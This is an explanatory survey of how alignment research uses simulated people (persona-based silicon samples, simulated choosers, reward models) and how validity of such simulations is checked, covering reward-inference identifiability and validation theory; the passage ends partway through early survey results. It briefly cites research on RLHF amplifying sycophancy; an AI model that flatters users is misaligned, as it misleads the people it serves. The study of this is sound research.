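# Simulated evidence about human values in AI alignment, and how its validity is checked

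## What is simulated, what it stands for, and why alignment research uses it

Simulated evidence about human values is information about what people want, think or approve of, produced by a model of people instead of collected from them. Researchers use it in AI alignment, the technical work of making AI systems act reliably on human values. They need a lot of information about those values, and collecting it from people is slow and expensive.

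Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Skill at prediction does not make a model helpful or safe, so developers train it further on preference feedback. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new responses according to what the raters would probably have preferred. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that some methods skip the separate reward model but still learn from a dataset of preferences.

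### Why researchers simulate people

Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment. Some replaced human raters because people were too expensive or too slow, and others because people seemed an unreliable source on their own preferences. Social scientists give further reasons, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Simulated respondents do not get tired, so a questionnaire can be longer. They can stand in for members of small minorities or elites who rarely answer surveys, for people from the past, and for participants in studies that would put real people at risk. Alignment teams soon run into this last problem, since they cannot give patients dangerous medical advice to see who follows it.

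Simulations are also repeatable. A researcher can change one word in a question and ask it again of the same simulated respondents, who have no memory of the first round. Hou and Wang (2026) warn in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that repetition lets researchers measure the simulator's behaviour more precisely but does not narrow the gap between the simulator and real people.

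Simulated people also let researchers test whether a method for inferring values from choices works. The researcher specifies a simulated person's values, generates choices from them, and checks whether the method recovers those values. Researchers can't do this with a real person because they can't look up that person's true values.

Critics doubt that the savings are worthwhile. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) cites a warning that when simulated user research replaces contact with people, it can create an illusion of human involvement while the people concerned go unheard. This concern is stronger for simulated raters, which replace people who would otherwise have had a small say in how the system behaves, than for simulated people whose values a researcher has made up, which replace nobody.

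### Simulator, target and use

Suppose the developer of an AI assistant wants to check whether users prefer cautious medical answers. The developer writes 1,000 personas, which are short descriptions of people by age, education, country and health. It gives each persona to a language model, tells the model to answer as that person, and asks which of two replies to a medical question is better. The cautious reply lists several possible causes and recommends seeing a doctor, while the direct reply names the most likely cause. In this example, 700 of the 1,000 synthetic respondents choose the cautious reply.

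According to Hou and Wang, the simulator includes the particular release of the language model, as well as the instructions, the wording and order of the options, the procedure for drawing and reading the answers, and the treatment of refusals. Changing any of these may change the 700.

The target is the people the developer wants to learn about and the relevant fact about them, such as the share of the assistant's adult users this year who would choose the cautious reply if they had the symptom themselves. Alignment papers often don't specify the target. Of those that Smart and colleagues read, 91% did not specify which group's values they were about.

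The use is what the developer will do with the result. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) sorts uses by how much they require of the model. Exploratory use means generating hypotheses or checking the wording of questions; the developer might discover, for example, that "cautious" is ambiguous. Substitutive use means replacing a human sample with a synthetic one, for example to compare older and younger users. Predictive use means forecasting how a population will respond to something new, such as a more cautious assistant. Alignment adds a use with higher stakes than most surveys have, because the developer may train a reward model on the 1,000 choices and adjust the assistant to favour replies that score well. An error in the simulation then affects the replies that every later user receives.

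Hullman and colleagues describe two approaches. In "simulate-then-validate", a team uses simulated results to help decide what to ask real people. In "validate-then-simulate", the team checks the simulator against people in one setting, then relies on it in a related setting where the team has no human answers. Only validate-then-simulate assumes that agreement in one setting carries over to another.

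### From persona to answer, preference and value

Three inferences lie between a description of a user and a claim about values, and each of them drops something.

Simulating an answer from a persona leaves out individual differences. People who fit the same description disagree with one another, and even one person's answers vary. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind when asked. Someone who has just read about a misdiagnosis may answer the medical question differently a week later. A language model with a persona tends to give the typical answer for the profile. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in simulated answers as in real ones.

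A respondent's answer is a stated opinion, and treating it as a preference leaves out the situation in which the person would choose. A preference is an ordering of options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that one can read such an ordering as a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement. These can differ within one person. For example, a user may sincerely call the cautious reply better but act on the direct one when they have chest pain at night.

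Researchers who learn rewards from choices usually assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of choosing option *c* is proportional to exp(β*U*(*c*)). *U*(*c*) is the expected worth of the option to the person, and β is a rationality parameter. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two replies, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in worth. In the medical example that is ln(700/300), or about 0.85. A population of 1,000 people who each lean mildly towards caution could produce the same 0.85 as one in which 700 insist on caution and 300 cannot stand it. A single default would suit the first population, but the second would need a setting that users can change.

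Inferring values from preferences leaves out the reasons behind those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "values" to mean evaluative concepts such as health, honesty or helpfulness, which give people reasons to prefer one thing to another. On their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a preference ordering alone is little guide to how someone would want it extended to new cases. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that preferences mix values with other signals. One respondent may choose the cautious reply because she cares about her health, another because he distrusts machines, and a third because that reply was longer and more polite. All three choices look the same in the data. The respondents' preferences differ when the symptoms suggest a stroke, because the one who cares about her health now wants a direct instruction to call an ambulance.

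The chain does not include value formation, the process by which people come to hold and revise their values. A thousand answers collected on a single day give no information about this process. For example, users who spend a year with an assistant that tells them to see a doctor for every headache may come to want less caution, or to expect it everywhere.

A simulator can therefore reproduce one of these things and miss another. It might match the 70% who say they prefer caution but miss that most of them act on the direct reply. Or it might capture how values relate to one another. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports that models prompted with values reproduce the circular pattern of compatible and conflicting values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz described in people. Reproducing that pattern doesn't show which medical reply anybody would choose.

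Alignment research often doesn't distinguish values from preferences. Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the papers they reviewed neither defined nor described values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. The 82% is probably due partly to sampling, since the reviewers started from four well-known papers on training assistants with human preferences and followed the work that cites them. The reviewers also agreed with one another only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. But a separate review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), also found that authors used values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, whose raters considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness before training reduced their feedback to one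 reward signal.

### Verification, validation and adequacy for purpose

Verification checks that a program does what its makers intended. In the medical example, this means confirming that each persona reached the model once, that the cautious reply came first in half of the prompts, and that the script did not count refusals as votes for caution. Validation checks that the output is informative about the target. A program can pass every verification test and still produce output that describes no real people. Lifelike output does not establish validity either, although *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on social simulation with language models relied mainly on believability.

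Researchers have long disputed how much validation can establish. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) discussed computer models of groundwater and of proposed nuclear waste sites. They used "verification" to mean showing that a model is true, a stricter sense than programmers use, and argued that nobody can do this for a model of a natural system. Natural systems are open, meaning that models of them need inputs and assumptions that scientists know only in part. Agreement with data does not prove a model either. If a woman plans to stay in whenever it rains, finding her at home does not show that it is raining. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel and make a faulty model look right.

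Errors can easily cancel out in the medical example. Suppose half of the real users are older and half younger, and 80% of the older and 60% of the younger prefer caution, which makes 70% overall. If three-quarters of the personas are younger, and the simulator chooses caution for 94% of the older personas and 62% of the younger, the total is again 70%. Hou and Wang describe this pattern in general terms. A population average combines each group's size with its average answer, and errors in the two can offset each other. A developer who compares only the totals will see a perfect match, even though the simulated gap between the age groups is 32 points instead of 20.

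Oreskes and colleagues concluded that a fit with observations partially confirms a model, to a greater or lesser degree, and that models are mainly valuable as heuristics for guiding further study. A good fit to past data also did not guarantee accurate forecasts. They cite five follow-up studies of earlier forecasts, and none found that the model had predicted accurately.

The philosopher Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, also worries about overconfidence, but argues that evaluators should test whether a model is adequate for a purpose, and that even "confirming the model" is the wrong aim. Modellers usually know from the outset that some of their assumptions are false, and if they treat one success as support for the whole model, people may trust other results that do not deserve it. In Parker's account, a model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves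 the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve it. Either way, the model has to suit the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal together. More realism does not always help, since a model can be too complex for its users to find the explanation in it. *Too Human to Model* (2025) similarly argues that language-model agents are too detailed to serve as an abstraction and too artificial to serve as an explanation.

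Evaluators can sometimes test a model's adequacy directly by trying it in a sample of its intended uses. For example, the developer could show the same two replies to real users. Where direct testing is impossible, evaluators can still test the model indirectly. Parker gives the example of a model of how radioactive material would spread from a local reactor. Scientists don't want to wait for an accident to test it, so they test it on other materials in other places. If the terrain there is simpler, success gives only weak support for the model. Simulated patients in an emergency raise the same difficulty.

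One objection to Parker's view is that it sets too high a standard, because evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a model is adequate. Parker answers that they can then look for an easier purpose. The developer might drop the 70% figure and claim only that some users may find caution off-putting, which is reason enough to ask them. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises a different problem, using an example from microbiome research to argue that the standard works poorly when the people who generate data and the people who use them are separate. This seems a real difficulty for alignment, where a university group may publish simulated preferences and a company may later train a reward model on them for a product the group never considered.

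### Levels at which a simulation can match people

Testing adequacy requires saying which pattern in human answers has to be right. Hou and Wang distinguish six levels of evidence, from individual responses up to valid statistical inference. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, sort the criteria into predictive, distributional and substantive validity and tie each to a use. For questions about values, a simulation can match people at these levels:

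- One person's answer: the simulation of a particular user picks the reply that this user picks. Personalised assistants need this.
- A population's distribution: the simulated and real shares for each reply agree. A decision about the default needs this.
- Relations among answers: if people who want caution about medicine also want it about money, so do the simulated ones.
- Subgroup contrasts: the difference between older and younger users has the right sign and size.
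- Effects of an intervention: a label saying that a doctor has reviewed the reply shifts simulated choices as much as real ones.
- Change over time: simulated preferences move as real ones do over a year of use.

A simulator can succeed at one level and fail at another. Suppose that 70% of real users prefer caution and that nothing in the personas predicts which ones. A simulator that gives every persona the cautious answer agrees with the matching real person 70% of the time, but its answers split 100 to 0 instead of 70 to 30. A simulator that gives the cautious answer to a random 70% of personas matches the distribution exactly but agrees with the matching real person only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Hou and Wang explain that a simulator that generates each answer independently from a profile can also get every question right on average but miss how answers to different questions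 are related among people who share that profile.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had language models play a cooperation game that people had played before. Among the people, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. The model the researchers selected reproduced this pattern better than it reproduced the variety among individual players.

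The main kinds of simulation in alignment research differ in what stands in for people and in the decision that depends on them.

| Kind of simulation | What stands in for people | Alignment decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated choosers | A formula that turns known values into choices | Which method to use for inferring values from behaviour |
| Synthetic survey respondents | A language model with personas | Whose opinions an assistant should reflect, and what its defaults should be |
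| Synthetic experiment participants | A language model in the place of a study's subjects | Which findings about choice and moral judgement to build on |
| Digital twins | A model built from one real person's answers or interviews | How an assistant should act for that person |
| Simulated raters | A model that compares AI outputs | Which responses training should reward |
| Simulated users | A model that plays the human side of a conversation | Whether an assistant is ready for release, and what to train it on |
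| Simulated societies | Many interacting agents | How AI systems and rules might change shared values over time |

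## Simulated choosers in the theory of reward learning

The simplest simulated person is a formula that turns the worth of each option into choices. Researchers use it to test methods that developers will later apply to real choices, not to learn what real people value. The test results carry over only if real people choose roughly as the formula does.

### Inferring a reward from choices

A reward function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from behaviour.

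Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of how people choose, because behaviour depends on what people know and can do as well as on what they want. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travel preferences, gives the example of somebody who often stays at home. An algorithm may infer that this person likes being there, when they actually have a child to look after or no transport they can use. If the model leaves out childcare, the algorithm includes the effect of childcare in the reward it infers.

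Most researchers assume a Boltzmann-rational chooser, for whom ln[P(A)/P(B)] = β[*U*(A) − *U*(B)], where *U* is reward and β is the rationality parameter. Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, the inferred gap in reward is about 1 if β is 1, and about 0.5 if β is 2. The choices fit both values of β equally well, so the researcher has to fix β before inferring the gap. Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models, whether people or language models made the comparisons.

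A wrong β does little damage if the true β is the same throughout. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied decisions that unfold over many steps, where an action's worth includes everything likely to follow from it. They proved that such an error only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, so every plan keeps its rank. But if someone has a β of 2 on familiar questions and 1 on unfamiliar ones, choosing one of two options 73% of the time means a reward gap of 0.5 on a familiar question and 1 on an unfamiliar one. A learner that assumes a single β will treat the two gaps as equal.

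Another ambiguity remains even when the choice model is exactly right. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour identifies a reward only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. Suppose a woman discounts the future by 0.9 per step, so that a point one step from now is worth 0.9 points now. She gets 9 points for entering the kitchen, loses 1 for each extra step she stays, and loses 10 on leaving. If she leaves after one step, the loss is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 points at the time she enters, which cancels the gain. The gains and losses also cancel over longer visits. She therefore behaves as if the kitchen carried no points, and would do the same if every gain and loss were a thousand times larger.

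### Why behaviour alone does not identify preferences

These ambiguities arise even when researchers know how the person chooses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines the case where they don't. It splits a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which represents all the person's reasoning and biases and turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both parts from it.

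Suppose a man always chooses the direct medical reply over the cautious one. The direct reply may be worth 1 to him and the cautious one 0, and he picks whatever is worth most, or the direct reply may be worth −1 and the cautious one 0, and he picks whatever is worth least. Both accounts predict the same choice. More generally, for any planner *p*, however biased, we can define a reversed planner −*p* that treats a reward as *p* would treat its negative. Applying −*p* to −*R* then gives *p*(*R*), the original behaviour, in every situation, so watching the man for longer or in more settings cannot separate the two accounts. The problem remains even when the observer knows his behaviour perfectly, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

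Any other reward function also fits the observed behaviour, since it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simple ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same approach. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Turning (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) takes little more than two minus signs, so the programs for the two pairs have nearly the same length, and a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

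Simplicity favours some absurd accounts. In one, the man wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. In another, he is perfectly rational and his only wish is to do exactly what he does at each moment. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that a believable account, with real wants and real biases, takes a longer program. It has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number raises the price he would pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their formal results assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct account has the shortest program.

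Almost everyone would dismiss the reversed account, but not on the evidence of the man's behaviour. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are plausible and what behaviour is roughly sensible. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that an algorithm needs some too. Without them, whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, at least one reward function that fits the evidence implies a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

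Several assumptions make inference possible again, and each has a cost:

- People choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the reversed account, and the Boltzmann formula includes it. The cost is that a systematic mistake looks like a preference. Someone who tries to stop smoking every January and fails comes out as someone who wants to smoke.
- People have particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Researchers then have to list the biases, measure them, and decide which departures from the standard model are mistakes and which are tastes.
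- People have the same biases in all tasks, so an algorithm can learn them where the reward is known and apply them elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from data in 2019 and, as Skalse and Abate report, met significant practical challenges.
- People's own judgements about irrationality are right. These judgements differ between cultures and individuals, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

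*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead proposes training procedures and interfaces that lead people to state preferences in the way the learner's model assumes. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference comparisons.) This could make the inference more accurate, but the inferred preferences would then be those that trained raters express in a special interface. That may suit a task with an agreed goal, but it is harder to defend when the aim is to find out what people care about.

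### Biases that help inference and biases that mislead it

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) examines how much people's biases harm reward learning. It uses simulated people for two reasons. Experimenters cannot choose which biases a real person has, since people have a mixture of them, some still undiscovered. They also cannot find out a person's true reward by asking, because the biases may affect the answers too.

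The simulated choosers were variations on the standard equation for rational planning, in which the value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, under the best available action. Changing one part of the equation at a time produced eight kinds of irrational person, each with a bias of adjustable strength. One chooses noisily, following a Boltzmann distribution. Others misjudge their control over chance, expect good or bad luck, feel losses more than gains, care mostly about the most intense moment, or discount the future in one of three faulty ways.

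The first test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The simulated people made up to 30 moves, and the learner, which was given their bias, calculated how probable each reward function was. With enough moves, the learner did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one at some strength of every bias except the one about losses. Strong optimism improved the learner's results the most.

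Boltzmann-rational choices can reveal more about a person's rewards than perfectly rational ones. A rational person who prefers A to B always takes A, whether A is slightly better or far better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes A 73% of the time when the difference in reward is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so how often they choose A reveals the size of the difference. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

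In the driving test, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to work out which of four reward settings the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their setting, so the learner gained 0.004 of the 1.386 units of information it needed to identify the setting. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared a lot about speed. The learner gained 0.696 units from the three-step drivers, about half of what it needed.

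All of this assumes that the learner knows the bias. When Chan and colleagues simulated biased people but had the learner assume they were Boltzmann-rational, inference became much worse, and could be worse than ignoring the behaviour. Assuming the wrong bias made a much larger difference to inference than which bias the people had when the learner knew it.

A gridworld example shows how a learner can misjudge what a person values by assuming the wrong model of how she plans. A simulated person walks from square to square on a five-by-five board with icy squares, holes that subtract 10 points, and two reward squares worth between 0 and 4 points each. On ice, each move has a one-in-five chance of going sideways. In one case, a short-sighted person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away for her to consider. A Boltzmann-rational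 person would take this path only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational therefore overrates the bottom reward.

A simplified calculation that ignores distance and slipping and sets β to 1 gives a sense of scale. If the top is really worth 4 to her and the bottom 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that someone with these values would go to the bottom only about 5% of the time, while someone with the two values swapped would go there 95% of the time. Each walk to the bottom thus makes the swapped values about 20 times more likely relative to the true ones. After three walks the factor is about 8,000, so more data makes the learner surer of the wrong answer. A learner that knew she was short-sighted would conclude that the bottom is worth something to her and that these walks give no evidence about the top.

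The same short-sightedness helps the learner in another case on this board. A rational person detours around a hole to the larger reward, worth 4, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. Someone who plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so an informed learner can infer its value from their choice.

The learner's model does not have to be perfect. In many of the random problems, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that assumed people were short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it.

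### How a small error in the model affects the inferred reward

Chan and colleagues chose the biases they varied. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether improving the model of the person always improves the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of choice probabilities agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other.

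Their first theorem shows that a small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. It applies to any decision problem with a continuous range of actions, any model of the person, any set of observed actions and any tolerance, however small. In each case, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities stay within the tolerance of the model in every situation, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, but the squared error between their true reward and the inferred one is more than half of the largest that the range of rewards allows.

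The proof constructs this person to fit the observed data. Suppose that the reward depends on one number between 0 and 1, and that people with a high number tend to choose high actions. A learner sees a single action close to 1 and infers a number close to 1. But the person's real number is close to 0, and they have one quirk, a huge attraction to a tiny interval around that action. The interval can be so narrow that the quirk barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but the only observation falls inside it. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the observed data.

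Their second theorem bounds the error under two conditions. One reward function must fit the data best, with no ties. And the choice probabilities, for both the real person and the model, must be strongly log-concave in the reward. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the curve is a single hump that bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount *c*. Roughly, an action that loses appeal as the reward parameter rises cannot regain it later. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Under these conditions,

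expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between person and model

where the average runs over the situations that the person actually gets into. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

The bound can still be loose. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence by the error in the discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. If there are five actions, rewards are at most 1, and the learner assumes a factor of 0.9 when the person's is 0.8, their formula allows a divergence of up to 50. The squared error in the reward can then be as large as 100/*c*, which guarantees little unless *c* is large. They also give a simple navigation problem that violates the log-concavity condition.

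They then tested whether ordinary human biases lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In three gridworlds, the task was to infer the value of a goal beyond lava, and the simulated people were either short-sighted or too confident that their moves would go as planned. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the task was to infer the pad's position, and the simulated players misjudged the power they needed or were still learning the game. In each test, small errors in the model of the human came with small errors in the inferred reward.

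For the human test, ten colleagues at Berkeley played Lunar Lander, and many crashed because they did not allow for gravity. The researchers trained one program to imitate all ten, treated it as the true human, and gave the learner a series of models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation. The inferred landing position became more accurate as the model came closer to the imitation. This is encouraging, but the models moved in a straight line towards the correct one, and researchers trying to improve a model of people don't know which direction leads there. The game had also told the players where to land, so the test showed that the method could recover a goal people had been given, which is easier to check than a value they hold.

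Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They object that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity normally holds. They also object that numerical distance is a poor measure of error in a reward. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for caution are numerically close but lead to opposite replies. Skalse and Abate therefore measured error by how differently two rewards rank courses of action, on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

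The woman in the kitchen shows how this can happen. Her discount factor is 0.9, so a gain of 9,000 points on entering and a loss of 10,000 on leaving cancel out, and she behaves as she would if the reward function gave the kitchen no points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the loss on leaving is worth 9,500 points, so each short visit loses 500. The two reward functions then recommend different behaviour. Since she behaves the same way under both, no single reward inferred from her behaviour can be close to both.

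Both sets of results are correct, since they concern different questions. Hong and colleagues allowed the reward to vary in only one number, within a game whose rules they knew. Skalse and Abate allowed every possible reward function and required a worst-case guarantee. Some of their worst cases are odd, and one proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, which Skalse and Abate admit is improbable. I would not rely on the linear bound to infer people's values, because nobody knows a real person's discount factor exactly and one number cannot describe a person's values.

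### Circular tests

Many tests of reward learning are easier than any of these. The researcher picks a reward function, uses the Boltzmann formula to generate choices from it, and gives those choices to a learner that assumes the same formula. If A is worth 1 more than B, the simulated person picks A about 73% of the time, and the learner recovers the gap of 1 by taking the logarithm of the odds. With enough choices, the estimate can be arbitrarily precise. Success shows that the algorithm and the code work, which is verification. It gives no evidence that people choose this way, because the simulated person and the learner were both built on the same formula.

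Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, ran this kind of test and then went beyond it. They compared two accounts of how people judge short clips of behaviour. On the usual account, people prefer the clip that collects more reward. On the alternative, they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that comes closer to the best possible decisions. The two accounts give different predictions when one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has collected more reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

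When rewards were inferred under each account from choices simulated with that same account, the regret account led to better behaviour. People's choices would therefore be more informative if they followed the regret account. To test whether they do, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid. The regret account predicted these preferences better, and the rewards inferred with it led to better driving.

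Even in this test, the researchers set the goal. They taught participants the reward function, in dollars, so that they could check the result. They also removed anyone who preferred driving into a sheep, reasoning that such a person had misunderstood the task or was not paying attention. That was sensible here, but it relied on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. In a study of people's own values, researchers would have no known reward function to help them decide whom to remove.

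An easier way to avoid this circularity is to generate choices with one model and learn from them with another, as Chan and colleagues did. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) did this for the methods that train language models. Its simulated people were close to indifferent until the gap in reward between two options became large. At the most extreme setting, they pick the better option 56% of the time when the gap is 1 and 94% of the time when it is 2. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann formula takes the logarithm of the odds and gets 0.24 and 2.76. It therefore estimates the second gap to be more than eleven times the first, when it is actually twice as large, and this error distorts trade-offs in a way that a wrong β does not.

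Kallus ran the simulation 1,000 times with 1,000 comparisons each. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method that assumes the Boltzmann formula, did worse as the simulated people's choices departed further from that formula. His own method, which estimates from the data how the difference in reward affects choice, did best throughout. It still assumes that choices depend only on that difference, plus noise unrelated to the options' content. If people favour longer replies without valuing length, the method will treat length as something they value.

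### Recent work on wrong choice models

Sometimes no reward function can reproduce people's choices, whatever curve is used to turn reward differences into choice probabilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences can form a cycle when different features decide different comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four replies. People prefer the second reply to the fourth 98% of the time, the fourth to the third 94% of the time, and the third to the second 64% of the time. Averaged over the pairs the model would produce, the log-odds favor the first two replies over the last two. But the Bradley-Terry reward that best fits the same preferences gives the first two a lower average. Training on that reward would push the model in the wrong direction, and collecting more comparisons would not help.

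Differences between people cause a separate problem, as in the medical example with the 70% majority. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that identifying the mixture of preferences among raters requires rankings of three or more replies, so pairwise comparisons are not enough.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann formula but argues for setting β separately for each response. Earlier methods used one β for a whole type of feedback or situation, which also discounted the answers of people who had avoided the bias. Lowering β gives a suspect choice less weight, but as long as β stays positive, the choice still counts as weak evidence for the option the person picked, even if a bias led them to pick the worse one.

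People also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that an exactly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of every action's value, which someone new to a task does not have. It studies people who are still learning to act well, and finds that observing their improvement is not enough to infer all their preferences. If a commuter soon settles on the best route, for example, an observer can't tell how the other routes compare. To reveal the full set of preferences, the person must keep choosing worse options some of the time, and the paper's guarantees depend on how often the person visits each situation.

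## Simulated answers compared with surveys of values and opinions

A silicon sample is the set of answers a language model gives to a questionnaire while playing many described people in turn. It is meant to reproduce opinions that real people already hold, whereas in tests of reward learning, researchers invent the simulated people's values. Researchers can check how close the simulated answers come by giving real people the same questionnaire.

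### How researchers make and score a silicon sample

Surveys of values often include questions about which qualities children should learn. Suppose respondents choose whether independence matters more (A), obedience matters more (B), or both matter equally (C).

Researchers first need profiles of the people to simulate. Some copy them from a real survey, so that each synthetic respondent has the age, education and region of an actual one. Others have a language model invent them, in which case the mix of people may be wrong as well as their answers. Hou and Wang warn that party membership and earlier opinions reveal a lot about how someone will answer a political question, so a test that includes them is a poor guide to how well the simulator will do with age and education alone.

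Bisbee and colleagues tried several prompts for their 2024 study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. According to its *Supporting Information*, they first asked the model to imagine being a certain person, and it often refused or replied in free text that was hard to process. Telling it to answer from the person's perspective, with only the political knowledge that person would have, helped avoid refusals. They then specified a table with a row for each group the person had to rate and a column for the score.

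One way to turn the model's output into answers is to have it reply many times and count the replies. Another is to read off the probabilities it assigns to the first word or symbol of its reply. Suppose these are 45% for A, 27% for B, 18% for C and 10% for everything else. Dropping the last 10% and dividing the others by 0.9 gives 50%, 30% and 20%, a full distribution from a single query. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) chose the second method in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* because they had 2,420 population groups to simulate for every model and setting.

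The researcher can also ask the model for the percentages directly, and the choice of method affects the result. Hou and Wang cite one comparison in which percentages obtained this way came closer to human distributions than repeated simulated answers did. They cite another, of eight methods, in which restricting the model to the permitted options worked best overall for political questions. They also describe a test in which shuffling the order of the answers moved many models' distributions towards an even split, so part of what had looked like opinion probably came from an option's letter or position.

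If the mix of profiles differs from that of the population, the researcher weights the answers. For example, if 70% of the synthetic respondents are under 50 but half the population is, each younger respondent counts as 5/7 of a person and each older respondent as 5/3. Weighting corrects the mix but doesn't change the answers within each group.

The simplest score is the average gap between the simulated and real shares for each answer. If real people split 40/40/20 on the question about children and the silicon sample splits 50/30/20, the gaps are 10, 10 and 0 points, or 6.7 on average. Other scores compare differences between groups or relations among answers. The human survey also has errors, because some people could not be reached or would not take part. Hou and Wang advise researchers to keep the survey's weights and report its precision.

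### Early results

Argyle and colleagues made the method widely known in 2023 with *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short descriptions based on real US survey respondents, and it reproduced some of the patterns in Americans' political answers.

Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT profiles of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and asked it to rate how warmly each person felt towards various groups. According to Hou and Wang's summary, the average ratings were close to the human ones, but the spread of answers and the results for subgroups differed. The regression coefficients, which measure how much a rating changes with a characteristic such as age when other characteristics stay the same, differed from the human ones in 48% of cases. Minor changes to the prompt's wording changed the distribution of answers,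 and the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period.

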